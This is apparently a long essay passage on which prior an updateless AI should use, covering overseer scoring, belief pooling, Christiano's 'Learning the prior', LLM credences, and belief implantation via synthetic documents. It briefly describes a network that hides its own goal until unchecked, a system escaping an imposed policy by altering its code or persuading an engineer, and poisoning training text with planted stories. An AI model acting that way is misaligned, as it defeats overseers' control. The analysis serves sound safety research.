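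The robot also has to use its own beliefs to estimate the human's credences, which are probably incoherent. Demski thinks errors in this estimate are less dangerous than a value learner's errors, because a robot that knows people would strongly disagree with a plan will not carry it out.

Dai raised a more basic objection. He was so unsure what his own credences should be that he doubted they contained anything he would want an AI to adopt uncritically. If probabilities measure how real each world is, he would want the AI to use its greater intelligence to find the correct ones. If they measure how much he cares about each world, he might want it to use his own credences. Demski answered that a policy chosen using Dai's credences could include searching for philosophical arguments and acting on them. Demski added that he accepted policy alignment only as far as he accepted updateless decision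 theory, "which is not entirely".

Worry about manipulation also gives designers a reason to use the credences they hold at build time. If a human approves a plan after the AI explains it, her credences have changed. A commenter pointed out that an AI aligned to her current credences would therefore be aligned to something it can manipulate. An AI that judges its policies by the designers' build-time credences gains nothing by changing their minds later. But honest persuasion then has no effect either, unless those credences already treated the designers' later opinions as evidence.

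### When the overseer's beliefs decide

Designers can also keep control by scoring what the system does. An approval-directed agent picks the action it expects an overseer to score highest. Arbital's *Approval directed agents* argues that this design tends to "fail gracefully". If a bored overseer judges proposals superficially, the agent does mediocre work and people soon notice. An agent with a badly specified goal, by contrast, has an incentive to hide the problem.

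Such a system has two ways of evaluating acts, the overseer's and the agent's own. In *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, Oesterheld (2019) asks which of them determines what the system does when one is causal and the other evidential. His example is Newcomb's problem. The agent can take only a closed box, or take both it and a second box that always holds $1,000. A predictor who is right 90% of the time has already put $1 million in the closed box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing if it expected the agent to take both. Under evidential decision theory, taking only the closed box has an expected value of $900,000 and taking both has an expected value of $101,000. Under causal decision theory, the agent should take both, because its choice cannot change the closed box's contents.

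Suppose the overseer sees how much money the agent ends up with and scores it on that. The overseer then learns nothing further from the agent's choice, so the agent tries to get the most money by its own decision theory, and a causal agent takes both boxes. Now suppose the money goes straight into a hidden investment and the overseer sees only which boxes the agent took. An evidential overseer will give a score of 900,000 for one box and 101,000 for two. Even a causal agent now takes one box, because its choice causes the score. Oesterheld proves for both decision theories that the overseer's theory determines the agent's choice if the overseer judges by the act alone, and that the agent's own theory determines it if the overseer judges by looking at the world.

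His proofs assume that the overseer knows everything the agent knows, so they do not cover two parties with different credences, but the arithmetic gives the same result for Alice. Suppose her overseer's credence that an opponent is crazy is 0.20, hers is 0.02, and she knows how the overseer calculates scores. If the overseer scores her policy as soon as she picks it, always daring earns −2 and swerving when dared earns −1, so she swerves. If the overseer waits and scores the outcome, she expects −0.2 from always daring, so she dares.

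Designers who want their own judgment to govern should therefore score the system before they see how things turn out. Oesterheld recommends this to those who want to leave decision-theoretic judgments to the overseer, though he warns that the scores will be less accurate and the agent may learn more slowly. An overseer who looks at both the act and the world has to make sure that the overseer's decision theory agrees with the agent's.

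### Which designers?

The critic's "our own prior" assumes that the people building the system agree. Suppose two designers have credences of 0.02 and 0.30 that an opponent is crazy, and the payoffs are the same as in the earlier game, where swerving when dared is worth −1.

| Credence used | Value of *p* | Worth of always daring | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First designer's | 0.02 | −0.2 | Always dare |
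| Second designer's | 0.30 | −3.0 | Swerve when dared |
| Equal-weight average | 0.16 | −1.6 | Swerve when dared |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.086 | −0.86 | Always dare |

To get the last figure, the designers convert their credences to odds of 0.02/0.98 ≈ 0.0204 and 0.30/0.70 ≈ 0.4286. The square root of the product is about 0.0935, which converts back to a probability of 0.0935/1.0935 ≈ 0.086. As with the two versions of Alice whose priors were 0.02 and 0.20, an ordinary average and an average of the log-odds lead to opposite policies. The weights also matter because, with an ordinary average, the system dares if the first designer's opinion gets more than 5/7 of the weight.

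Each method has a known defect. The result of averaging depends on whether the designers pool their credences before or after they learn something. Suppose both see evidence that is three times as likely if the opponent is crazy as if it isn't. If they update first, their credences become about 0.058 and 0.5625, which average 0.31. If they average first and then update, they get 0.36. The odds method gives 0.22 in either order.

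The result of the odds method, however, depends on how finely the designers divide up the possibilities. Suppose they split crazy opponents into reckless ones and ones who have wrongly predicted Alice's policy. The first designer divides her 0.02 into 0.018 and 0.002, and the second divides his 0.30 into 0.03 and 0.27. If they take the geometric mean of their probabilities for each type and for normal opponents, then rescale the three means to sum to 1, the total for crazy opponents falls from 0.086 to about 0.053, even though neither designer has changed their mind about how many opponents are crazy.

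Pooling gets harder if the designers also want different things. Suppose the first designer still counts a collision as −10, but the second counts it as only −3. Always daring is worth −0.2 to the first and −0.9 to the second, so both prefer it to swerving. If they average their credences (0.16) and their utilities for a collision (−6.5), always daring is worth −1.04 and the system swerves, although both prefer daring.

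Philippe Mongin proved in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation* (1995) that the problem isn't limited to simple averages. When people's probabilities and utilities both differ enough, no single probability and utility function can respect every preference they share, unless it copies one person's. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler replied in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (2004) that some shared preferences don't deserve respect. Two men may both want to fight a duel because each is sure he will win. They can't both be right, so their agreement is a poor reason to let them fight. If the group has to respect shared preferences only when its members agree on the relevant probabilities, its probabilities and utilities can both be weighted combinations of theirs.

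This gives some support to the ordinary average, and so to swerving, but it leaves the designers to choose the weights. It also treats the second designer's preference for daring as unreliable evidence of what the group should do, since his reason for daring differs from the first designer's. Whoever chooses the weights has a large influence on the system's policy. The company's engineers, its managers and the public might all have claims to be included.

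### Writing the beliefs down

Even a single designer can't state her prior in full. She can say that one stranger in fifty is crazy, but an updateless agent also needs her credences about situations she has never considered. The best-developed proposal for extracting human beliefs on this scale is Paul Christiano's *Learning the prior* (2020), which comes from AI alignment and was designed for forecasting.

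Christiano was worried about the prior neural networks already have. Many functions fit any set of training examples, and the training process favors some over others for reasons that have little to do with what anybody believes. *Notes on Learning the Prior*, a critical overview, explains that he thought this was dangerous because some questions have answers nobody can check. A network that gives the answers its overseers will most like fits the checkable examples as well as an honest network does, and it may be simpler. A network could also learn a goal of its own, predict well during training because that best serves the goal, and stop predicting well once nobody can check.

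Christiano's argument starts from universal priors, which give some weight to every computable pattern and end up agreeing with one another given enough data. Before they agree, a broad prior can favor programs that contain better priors, including programs that act as agents with goals. He wanted to give the system the right prior from the start, so that no program inside it could do better by using a different one. The eventual agreement between universal priors is even less help to an updateless agent.

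The aim of his scheme is to make predictions as a person would after learning from a set of past cases too large for anyone to read. For Alice, these might be records of a million encounters, each with a description *x* and an outcome *y*. The scheme works as follows:

1. Start with a text *z* of background claims, such as "one driver in fifty is crazy", and search for better versions of it.
2. Ask people how plausible *z* is before they see the records, and how likely each outcome *y* would be, given *x*, if *z* were true. A model learns to imitate these second judgments, because people could not make them for every record.
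3. Choose the text that maximizes log Prior(*z*) + Σ log *P*(*y* | *x*, *z*), where the sum runs over the past cases.
4. Have people use this text to forecast a random sample of the new cases, and train a model to imitate their forecasts on the rest.

The third step is Bayes' rule in logarithms. Suppose people give a credence of 0.8 to a text that says 2% of drivers are crazy and 0.2 to one that says 20% are. In ten recorded encounters, two drivers were crazy. The first text scores 0.8 × 0.02² × 0.98⁸ ≈ 0.00027, and the second scores 0.2 × 0.2² × 0.8⁸ ≈ 0.00134. The second text is now favored by about five to one, and nobody had to read all the records at once.

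In *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')*, Beth Barnes gives an example of what the human judgments add. Every husky in a set of labeled photographs is standing on snow. A network may learn that white pixels in the bottom half of the picture mean "husky", and then fail on a husky standing on grass. The description "a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks quite like a wolf" fits the photographs equally well, and people find it far more plausible. In Barnes's proposal, people would compare pairs of texts instead of reporting probabilities directly, and a model would learn a scoring function from their answers.

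The winning text expresses what people would believe after learning from the records. That is the goal in forecasting, but it could be too much knowledge for an updateless prior, and somebody would still have to decide which records to include, so the scheme doesn't solve the problem of the thin prior.

One commenter asked whether the scheme just moved the problem to the model that imitates people's forecasts, since that model has a strange prior too. Christiano replied that this matters little if the model is trained on a random sample of the cases it will face, because it doesn't have to generalize to a new kind of case. Another commenter pointed out that a model trained on *N* answers could still give a catastrophic answer once in every 10*N* cases, and the failure probably wouldn't appear in training. Christiano agreed that random sampling guarantees only good average behavior and that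 rare failures need a separate remedy. A third asked how anyone could learn a safe prior by starting from an unsafe one, since whatever corrupted the unsafe prior would have reason to corrupt the one learned from it.

The hardest problem has been deciding what *z* should be. If it is short enough to read, it can't contain everything a large network learns. Barnes doubts, for example, that words could efficiently convey how proteins fold. She suggests *z* might instead be a neural network with notes on what its parts do, so people could judge whether the notes make sense. Christiano first imagined a text much longer than the network, with another model to help people consult it. About a year later he had moved away from that idea and thought *z* would have to reflect the structure of the original network. Geoffrey Irving, who also worked on the problem, wrote in April 2022 that *z* would probably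 end up being the network's weights. As *Notes on Learning the Prior* observes, the scheme might then turn into an attempt to interpret the network. Barnes said in a podcast interview that she didn't think they had anything in mind that would actually work.

An updateless system also needs information that past records can't supply. In Alice's game, the value of always daring depends on how strangers would respond to a driver who never gives way, and there may be no records of such a driver. The second term in Christiano's formula then has little or nothing to add up, so the choice between texts depends on how plausible people find them. Those people may be hired raters rather than the designers.

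## Could the beliefs a system absorbs from its training text serve instead?

Designers cannot write down their beliefs about every stranger their system will meet, but a language model trained on human writing will produce a numerical estimate for almost any question.

Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, describe where these figures come from. A language model takes a sequence of tokens (words or parts of words) and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. During training, the model predicts the next token in stretches of internet text, and it incurs a larger penalty the further its probability for the actual next token falls below 1. An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the penalty. Eventually, the model's probabilities come close to the frequencies in the text. Predicting the end of "Paris is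 the capital of" takes general knowledge, so the model learns some general knowledge in training. If one in five sentences about a stranger at the wheel calls him reckless, the model learns something that looks like a credence of 0.20.

### What exactly would the prior be?

"The model's prior" could mean the model's probabilities for the next word, the credences it states or bets on, or the collection of cases it was trained on. These can give different priors.

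Next-word probabilities describe text, and some of that text is fiction. Suppose nine-tenths of the writing about strangers on the road consists of traffic reports in which 2% of drivers are crazy, and one-tenth consists of thrillers in which 90% are. The overall figure is 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.108, which is just high enough for Alice to swerve when dared. But a good predictor would rarely use that figure. It would give about 0.02 when the prompt reads like a traffic report and about 0.90 when it reads like a thriller, so the model has no single credence for Alice to use until somebody chooses the prompt.

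Asking the model for a probability seems to avoid this difficulty, because the question is about drivers, not prose. But the probability it states may not be the one that guides its other answers. To check this, *AutoElicit* (2024) fits a simple statistical model to a network's predictions on many inputs. This reveals the prior the predictions imply, which can be compared with the prior the network states.

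### The training distribution as a prior

The collection of training cases resembles an updateless prior in a more interesting way. Suppose developers train a network on many situations. Let *D*(*w*) be the share of situation *w* in the collection, and let *R*(*w*, π) be the reward the network earns there if it follows policy π. Training searches for the policy with the highest average reward,

Σ *D*(*w*) × *R*(*w*, π),

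where the sum runs over all the situations. An updateless agent picks the policy with the highest Σ *P*(*w*) × *U*(*w*, π). This is the same formula with the agent's prior in place of the training shares and its utility in place of the reward. If the developers stop training once they release the network, nothing it observes afterwards changes its parameters. It therefore looks like an updateless agent whose prior is its training distribution, even if nobody wrote that prior down and the network could not report it.

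Suppose a network trains on driving records, half from towns where 2% of drivers are crazy and half from towns where 20% are. It sees a few encounters from one town and has to predict the next. To get the best average score, it should give a probability of 0.11 that the first driver it meets is crazy. One crazy driver makes the second kind of town ten times as likely as the first, so the best prediction rises to about 0.18. A network that predicts this way behaves as if it had started with the training distribution and conditioned on the evidence. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) cites several results showing that transformers, the type of network behind language models, can approximate Bayesian inference when researchers train them to do so.

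An ideal predictor trained on these towns would never give a figure above 0.20, however many crazy drivers it met, because no town in the collection had a higher share. A real network might generalize beyond its examples, but nobody could be sure how. A gap in the training distribution can therefore persist despite new evidence, just as a gap in a prior can.

The driving records do not show that the network is updateless, because what happens in one town does not depend on the network's predictions about another. In such cases, as with the urn, the best policy is the one an updateful agent would follow. The same is true of training on text, because the documents already exist and none of them depends on how the network would complete another.

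The resemblance can fail in counterfactual mugging, where the branches do interact. Let *q* be the probability that the network pays when Omega asks for $10. In half the training episodes the coin lands heads, and the network decides whether to pay. In the other half it lands tails, and Omega gives the network $100 with probability *q*. The average reward is 0.5 × (−10*q*) + 0.5 × 100*q* = 45*q* dollars, which is highest when the network always pays. Developers who built many networks and kept the one with the highest average would end up with one that pays.

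Common methods of reinforcement learning (training by reward) instead make the acts the network took in each episode more or less likely, depending on the reward. In a heads episode, paying costs $10 and refusing costs nothing, so training lowers *q*. In a tails episode, the network gets its money without acting, so the algorithm has no act to reinforce. Training therefore pushes *q* toward 0, and the average reward falls from $45 to nothing. The same training distribution can thus produce an agent that pays or one that refuses, depending on the algorithm.

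Evidence that language models treat their training distribution as a prior is also mixed. Filbry and colleagues cite Xie and others (2022), who proposed that a model learning from examples in its prompt is implicitly doing Bayesian inference about which task it faces. They also cite later findings that models weight evidence differently depending on its position in the prompt, and that they may be Bayesian only on average over the orders in which evidence could arrive. All this work is about inference, where updateful and updateless agents agree, so it gives little reason to expect that a model will honor a bargain between branches.

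### Do language models have credences?

Keeling and Street argue that researchers who attribute credences to language models usually mean that the models literally have mental states that, together with desires, explain their behavior. Keeling and Street think it plausible that such states exist but find the evidence inconclusive. Researchers can train a second network, called a probe, to predict from a model's internal activity whether a statement is true, and the probe does better than chance. The activity therefore carries information about truth, but it might not be a belief, and even if it is, the belief might not come in degrees.

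Keeling and Street then examine three ways of measuring credences. A researcher can ask the model how confident it is, but the model samples its answer from a probability distribution over tokens, so any single report is partly random. Asking the same question a hundred times and counting the answers removes some of the randomness, but the counts depend on settings the user chooses, such as the temperature, which makes the sampling more or less predictable. Suppose a model is asked whether an opponent is crazy and can only answer "yes" or "no". If it gives "yes" a probability of 0.20 at a temperature of 1, the probability falls to 1/17, or about 0.06, at a temperature of 0.5 and rises to 1/3 at a temperature of 2. Alice should always dare if the probability is 0.06, but swerve when dared if it is 0.20 or 1/3. Keeling and Street suggest using a temperature of 1, the usual value in training,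 and sampling from all the tokens. They still see no established reason why the counts should match the model's credences.

The remaining method is to treat the model's token probabilities as its credences, so that a probability of 0.20 for "Yes" perhaps means a credence of 0.20. The researcher has to add the probabilities of words that mean the same, such as "yes", "sure" and "absolutely", then divide by the total for all affirmative and negative answers, because some probability goes to irrelevant words such as "triangle". That still leaves out "probably" and "unsure", which express real attitudes, and there is no obvious way to combine a 70% probability of "Yes" with a 12% probability of "probably". The figures also change when the researcher rewords the question.

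Betz and Richardson (2023) are more optimistic. In *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning*, they trained models on carefully designed synthetic text and argued that these models had coherent degrees of belief and could revise them rationally. Their results are weaker evidence about models trained on ordinary human writing. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four criteria for treating something inside a model as a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs* treats the existence of such beliefs as largely an empirical question, and warns that asking the model is not enough to settle it. Hofweber, Hase and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, ask whether the norm that beliefs should cohere applies to language models. The wider dispute remains open, and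 Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, trace it to old disagreements about the nature of language and cognition.

How much this matters depends on what the developer plans to do. A developer who extracts numbers from a language model and installs them in a separate updateless program needs only one number for each question, so the model does not need to have mental states. Making the network itself the updateless agent is harder, because the number that matters is then whichever one drives the network's choices. Herrmann and Levinstein's criterion of use applies directly to this case.

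### What researchers have measured

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, adapted a method that psychologists use on people. They told GPT-4 the current age of a randomly chosen man and asked it to predict how long he would live. They then repeatedly drew a new age at random between 1 and the latest predicted lifespan and asked again. If each answer is a random draw from the model's updated beliefs, the answers eventually follow the model's prior, whatever the starting age. They ran 100 chains of 12 steps for each quantity they studied.

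The results mostly resembled those from people, though Zhu and Griffiths could often compare them only by eye because the human data existed only as published charts. GPT-4 estimated the pharaohs' reigns more accurately than people, who overestimate them because they apply modern lifespans to ancient Egypt. Zhu and Griffiths also used the method to get predictions about future events, because language models typically refuse to speculate about sensitive ones when asked directly. GPT-4's median dates were 2042 for superhuman AI and 2050 for a colony on Mars.

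In another experiment, researchers gave GPT-4 the results of ten coin tosses and asked it to estimate how often the coin would land heads. They then simulated ten tosses of a coin with that bias, asked again, and kept repeating the process. The estimates drifted toward 0 and 1, as they do with people, which suggested a prior that favored extreme biases. But a model with no such prior could produce the same pattern by repeating the proportion of heads in the last ten tosses. Chance would move that proportion up and down until all ten tosses came out the same, and then it could no longer change. Of 100 such chains, more than half would be stuck at exactly 0 or 1 by the twelfth step.

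The method therefore depends on whether the model samples its answers from its beliefs or computes a fixed answer. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025) uses the same coin task to distinguish these two patterns. In a 2026 experiment on a different model, the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, 95% of answers were identical across five repetitions of the same question. The method relies on random draws, so it is poorly suited to a model that consistent.

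*Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) also used biased coins. It found that showing a model a series of tosses affected its predictions more than telling it how the coin was biased. The models broadly updated as Bayes' rule requires, and their errors came mainly from their priors, which were often biased. An updateless system would keep judging its policies by its unreliable prior.

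Models that answer without first reasoning at length do worse. Filbry and colleagues tested several on a guessing game about animals and on an invented world of protein types. The models' final success rates were at least 30% below those of a program that applied Bayes' rule exactly. With reasoning switched on, Gemma-4-31B matched the exact program on the simpler version of the protein task. On a harder version that required simulation, Gemini-2.5-Pro made up simulation results until the researchers gave it a tool for running code, and then it matched the exact program too. However, Filbry and colleagues supplied the prior in the protein tasks, so these results show that a model can calculate with a prior it is given but leave open whether it has a usable one of its own.

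Filbry and colleagues also asked three models for probabilities of future events and looked for Dutch books, sets of bets that guarantee a loss. The probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes that cover every case should sum to 1, an event should never be more probable than a broader one that includes it, and two descriptions of the same event should get the same probability. When the researchers put related questions in separate chats, nearly every model broke each rule in more than half the scenarios. When they put the questions in one chat, Gemini-2.5-Pro broke the rules in three of the 30 scenarios and Gemma-4-31B in one. The researchers conclude that the models can apply the rules but lack a persistent representation shared across conversations. An updateless agent needs such a representation because it judges every decision by the same prior.

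In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) measured the size of the inconsistencies. They showed 15 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the recent returns on a stock and asked how likely the next day's return was to fall in various ranges, with each question in a separate session. In one case a model gave 0.4000 and 0.3833 for two adjacent ranges but 0.8167 for the two combined. The first two sum to 0.7833, so a gambler trading at the model's probabilities could buy bets on the separate ranges, sell a bet on the combined range, and make a certain profit.

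Their score is the guaranteed profit per dollar staked. It also equals the largest change to any one probability when the whole set is adjusted as little as possible to make it consistent, about 1.1 percentage points in this case. The average score ranged from 0.2 points for GPT-OSS-120B to 20 points for Mistral Small 3.2. A 20-point error could turn Alice's 0.02 into 0.22 and reverse her policy, while a 0.2-point error would hardly ever matter. But irrelevant remarks in the prompt, such as "I had coffee this morning" or a note that the user's phone battery was at 70%, raised GPT-OSS-120B's score as much as tenfold. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) similarly reports that irrelevant evidence lowers a model's confidence in its answers, although such evidence should make no difference.

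Asking GPT-OSS-120B about all 14 ranges at once almost eliminated the inconsistency. That helps if a developer wants probabilities for one stock, but no prompt could list everything an updateless agent might encounter. Andrews and Sarkar also note that consistent forecasts can be inaccurate. For example, a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by 150% is consistent.

### Writing beliefs in after training

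Developers can also change what a model has absorbed. They choose a claim, have a language model write thousands of news articles, textbook passages and scripts that take the claim for granted, and continue training on these documents. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) followed a method that Wang and others described in 2025, using 10,000 documents for each of 25 claims. For comparison, the paper also trained a model to accept whatever claims a developer put in a marked part of its prompt. This worked better than stating the claim to an ordinary model, but the resulting beliefs gave way more easily than those implanted by documents when a user argued against them over several turns.

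An updateless prior must resist argument. If Alice's opponent can talk her credence up from 0.02 to 0.20 before they start driving, he can get her to swerve. A developer who wanted to instill a credence of 0.02 would therefore do better to train it in than to write it in the prompt. But training in one claim does not guarantee a coherent prior. The model's credences in related claims could stay unchanged, and it may still give different credences in separate conversations.

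Training on fabricated documents can change a model's beliefs even when the model can tell that they are fabricated. *Believe It or Not* (2025) reports that a Llama model, before training on a set of synthetic documents, rated most of them as highly artificial, often nearly as artificial as documents that carried an explicit warning. Training on them still changed its beliefs, and the models that had absorbed the documents' claims rated the documents as more realistic than the original model had.

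### Who would be choosing the prior?

The strongest reason to use beliefs learned from text is that the text comes from far more people than any design team includes. It covers centuries of threats, treaties and feuds, and GPT-4's estimates for the pharaohs show that a model can sometimes do better than ordinary people. By contrast, the scheme for deliberately learning a human prior still lacks a workable way to write that prior down.

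Training text covers a wide range of beliefs, but it is not a fair sample of opinion. It gives the most weight to whoever writes the most, and it pools people who disagree, whether or not they would accept the combination. In Demski's defense of open-minded updatelessness, the right prior is one that people endorse, and nobody endorses a mixture of accident statistics, thrillers and mistaken rumors as a description of the road. Training text also makes the problem of the thin prior worse, because it contains far more digits of pi than most people know.

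Anyone who publishes can also try to change the mixture. Opponents who want Alice to swerve could gain by filling the internet with stories about reckless drivers, because normal opponents can safely dare her once her prior on reckless drivers exceeds 1/10. The experiments with synthetic documents suggest that such stories could work even if they were obviously fake, though a few thousand documents would have much less influence among the billions in a full training set. Bargains between branches are easier to manipulate this way, because large stakes can make up for a small credence. A system with a credence of only 0.01 that it will meet No-mega instead of Omega pays Omega when No-mega's reward is $100, but refuses if planted text leads it to expect a reward of more than $4,455.

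Martín Soto argued in a comment that there is no general way to tell in advance which updates are safe, because an agent that updates can lose to anyone who punishes the update, while an agent that doesn't may stay wrong forever. He therefore wanted researchers to study the particular beliefs people have and the world they live in. Among other things, he suggested finding robust and safe ways to extract information from humans, and added, "Suddenly LLM pre-training becomes safety work". Pre-training is the initial stage in which a network learns from text. Demski replied that he was more interested in which AI designs people should build, and that theories with simplifying assumptions can still guide that choice.

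If a system took its prior from its training text, Soto's remark would be literally true. Engineers already decide how much fiction to include, which websites to filter out and how often to repeat a reliable source, and these decisions would set the odds the system used to judge every later bargain. In the invented mixture of traffic reports and thrillers, cutting the thrillers from a tenth of the text to a twelfth would lower the overall figure from 0.108 to about 0.093, and a system using the lower figure would always dare.

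## Should it be the system's own beliefs, once it can reason about commitment?

Instead of installing an updateless prior, developers could build an ordinary updateful system and let it discover, as people on LessWrong did, that an agent can gain by binding its later self. The system would then choose its policies using whatever credences it held when it made the discovery.

### How an updateful agent becomes updateless

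Suppose an updateful agent learns on Monday that Omega will play counterfactual mugging with it on Tuesday, using a coin tossed that day. Given the agent's Monday beliefs, paying is the better policy, but the agent foresees that it will refuse if it sees heads. So it has a reason to sign a contract or rewrite its own code before the toss. The agent needs no new theory of rationality to do this, because binding itself is the act with the highest expected utility on Monday.

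An agent that expects many such situations cannot sign a contract for each. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* describes a shortcut called "generalized precommitment", in which the agent commits once to doing whatever it would have been good to have committed to. The agent has to judge what would have been good by the credences it holds when it makes this commitment. That moment becomes its time 0, and it is updateless from then on.

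Which predictions an agent binds itself for depends on the decision theory it starts with. Suppose Omega predicted the agent's behavior on Sunday. A causal agent that binds itself on Monday cannot affect that prediction, so it expects only a half chance of handing over $10, an average loss of $5. It will bind itself for predictions that Omega has yet to make. An evidential agent may treat its choice on Monday as a sign of what Omega predicted on Sunday, and so bind itself for past predictions as well as future ones.

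### What the agent can no longer bargain over

If the agent becomes updateless on Wednesday, after seeing Tuesday's toss land heads, its credence in tails is already 0. Its new prior therefore makes paying for that toss a certain $10 loss, so it refuses, although it will pay for future tosses. Weaker evidence, such as a witness's report, can also lead it to refuse if the evidence lowers the agent's credence in tails enough.

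By the time a system can reason about commitment, it will probably have read a great deal and so ruled out many branches. This is the thin prior problem again, and waiting makes it worse.

Knowledge can also undermine bargains with other agents. Finnveden's *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?* describes two agents who each have a 50% chance of gaining power and could agree that whoever gains it will help the other. If helping lowers the winner's utility by 10 and raises the loser's by 30, the agreement is worth 0.5 × 30 − 0.5 × 10 = 10 to each agent before either knows the result. An agent that learns it has won before going updateless would only lose 10 by helping, so it no longer has a reason to keep the bargain.

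### Alice binds herself

In the game of Chicken, the updateful Alice gets −1 in every encounter because every opponent knows she will give way. Between encounters, she can consider binding herself to always dare, which is worth −10*p*. With 0.12, the table's hypothetical figure for the system's own credence, always daring is worth −1.2. This is less than −1, so she keeps swerving when dared, and going updateless doesn't change her behavior. If her credence were 0.05, always daring would be worth −0.5, and she would gain 0.5 per encounter by binding herself.

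Here too, the value of committing depends on when she does it. If the other car is already coming at her, she is certain that this opponent has dared, so binding herself would cause a collision and could help her only against later drivers.

As long as Alice swerves, she cannot learn *p* from her own driving, because normal and crazy opponents all dare. To learn how many drivers are crazy, she would have to watch what happens to drivers who never give way, or rely on what she has read. She could collect the evidence herself only after committing, when it might be too late to influence her.

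Whether it comes too late depends on the prior she had at time 0. Demski and colleagues illustrate this with a version of counterfactual mugging in which the coin is biased, every bias is equally likely, and Omega first shows the agent some practice tosses. After ten heads in a row, the probability of another head is 11/12. In one version, when the final toss lands tails, Omega gives the agent $100 if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads after those same ten tosses. The best policy is to pay only if the probability of heads is below 10/11, so the agent refuses. In the other version, Omega gives the $100 with a probability equal to the agent's overall chance of paying, across all the practice tosses it might have seen. The best policy is to pay regardless of the practice tosses. An updateless agent therefore takes evidence into account when Omega's prediction is based on that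 evidence.

Alice could similarly go updateless early and still learn from later records of collisions, provided her opponents foresee what she would do given those records. Her prior must also treat the share of crazy drivers as unknown and the records as evidence about it. If it instead gives each new driver a separate 0.05 credence of being crazy, no record will stop her from daring. Her choices therefore depend on how much her prior allows for learning, as well as on the number it contains.

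### The case for letting the system choose

A system that chooses its own prior endorses it, so it would have no reason to escape the policy it bound itself to. Suppose instead that designers build an updateful system whose own credence is 0.12 and force it to follow the policy that is best at a credence of 0.02. By its own credence, it expects to lose 1.2 per encounter under that policy, instead of 1 under the one it prefers. It would give up as much as 0.2 per encounter to escape, perhaps by altering its code or by persuading an engineer to do so.

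The system may also know more than its designers did, for example because it has read thousands of accident reports that they never saw. Although the same reading rules out bargains, for a credence such as *p*, where the main danger is getting the number wrong, the extra knowledge is probably worth more than the lost bargains.

The system could use the credences it already has, so nobody would have to write down a prior. This works only if those credences are stable, and the language models that researchers have tested for Dutch books often gave inconsistent probabilities in separate conversations. A model that went updateless in one conversation might therefore start from a different prior than if it had done so in another.

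### Would an updateless agent undo its choice?

Another argument for the system's own prior is that a system that has chosen its prior has no motive to change it. *Understanding Trust* supports a version of this claim with several theorems. Demski and colleagues say that an agent's properties "tile" if the agent has no motive to change them over time. They study tiling because a safe design offers little protection if the system later rewrites it.

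In their model, a policy can include self-modifying acts, such as a robot altering its own circuits with a soldering iron. Each such act has a harmless double that looks identical from outside, such as pretending to solder. For any policy π, the effective policy eff(π) replaces every self-modifying act with its double and directly specifies the responses that the modification would have forced. Both policies produce the same outward behavior, but eff(π) never modifies the agent.

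The theorems need a fairness assumption, which rules out environments that reward or punish an agent for how it reaches its decisions. It would be fair to punish an agent for walking east, because it could walk another way, but not for being written in C++. Demski and colleagues state the assumption formally as follows:

if eff(π₁) = eff(π₂), then E(*u* | my policy is π₁) = E(*u* | my policy is π₂).

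Without some assumption of this kind, no theorem could hold, because an environment might simply punish every agent that left itself unmodified.

The first theorem is that UDT 1.1, which evaluates whole policies, never strictly prefers a self-modifying policy. For any self-modifying policy π, the policy eff(π) has the same effective behavior without self-modification, so by fairness it has the same expected utility. The agent could still modify itself when it is indifferent.

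Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because an agent that settles everything in one computation never has to trust a later self. UDT 1.0 chooses each response separately, so it does need that trust, and it can want to modify itself. In the experiment with $10 and $20, an agent that doubts it would choose $20 if the coin had landed the other way takes $10. If it could make itself choose $20 in that case, choosing $20 here would be worth the full amount, so it would prefer to modify itself.

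The second theorem rules out such traps by assumption. Demski and colleagues assume that if a policy is at least as good overall as the one the agent actually follows, then each act it prescribes looks at least as good, at the observation where it is prescribed, as the agent's actual act there. Now suppose UDT 1.0 strictly prefers a self-modifying act at some observation. By fairness, its effective policy is as good as its actual one, so the act the effective policy prescribes there must look at least as good as the modification. But that act modifies nothing, which contradicts the strict preference. Demski and colleagues concede that this is close to assuming the conclusion, because the agent trusts itself only by assuming that its own decisions are good.

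Their third theorem asks the agent to reason about its later self. It uses five assumptions:

- Each self-modification changes exactly one response and cannot force another self-modification.
- Modifying itself is worth the same to the agent as pretending to, given that its later response will be the one the modification would have forced.
- The agent knows that its later self will follow UDT 1.0, though not which act this will produce.
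- The agent expects a later response picked by joint maximization, together with its own best act now, to be worth at least as much as the best pair it could name.
- The agent is certain that the response its later self picks separately will be the one that joint maximization would pick.

The proof compares a self-modification with leaving the later self alone. By the second assumption, the modification is worth the same as pretending to modify and then getting the forced response. That cannot be worth more than the best available pair of acts in which the first modifies nothing. By the remaining assumptions, the agent expects to do at least as well by taking its best ordinary act now and letting its later self decide. An appendix contains a proof of the same conclusion from slightly different assumptions, including that knowing one response never changes which response is best elsewhere.

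The assumption about joint maximization is strong. Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. The agent also has to reason about its own expectations, which no practical method handles fully.

Every expected value in these proofs uses the same prior. The proofs hold whether Alice's credence is 0.12, 0.02 or a number an engineer picked at random, so the theorems are no evidence that a prior is good. They also apply to a system designed to be updateless from the start. Stability is therefore a reason to prefer the system's own prior only when the alternative is to impose a different prior on a system that already judges policies by its own credences.

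### The race to commit

An agent choosing its own time 0 may choose badly because others are choosing too. In *The "Commitment Races" problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) considers agents that act only on expected consequences and ignore how their options arose, even if someone created those options by making a threat. Such agents give in to credible threats, as the updateful Alice does, so each gains by committing before the others, like a driver in Chicken who throws the steering wheel out of the window.

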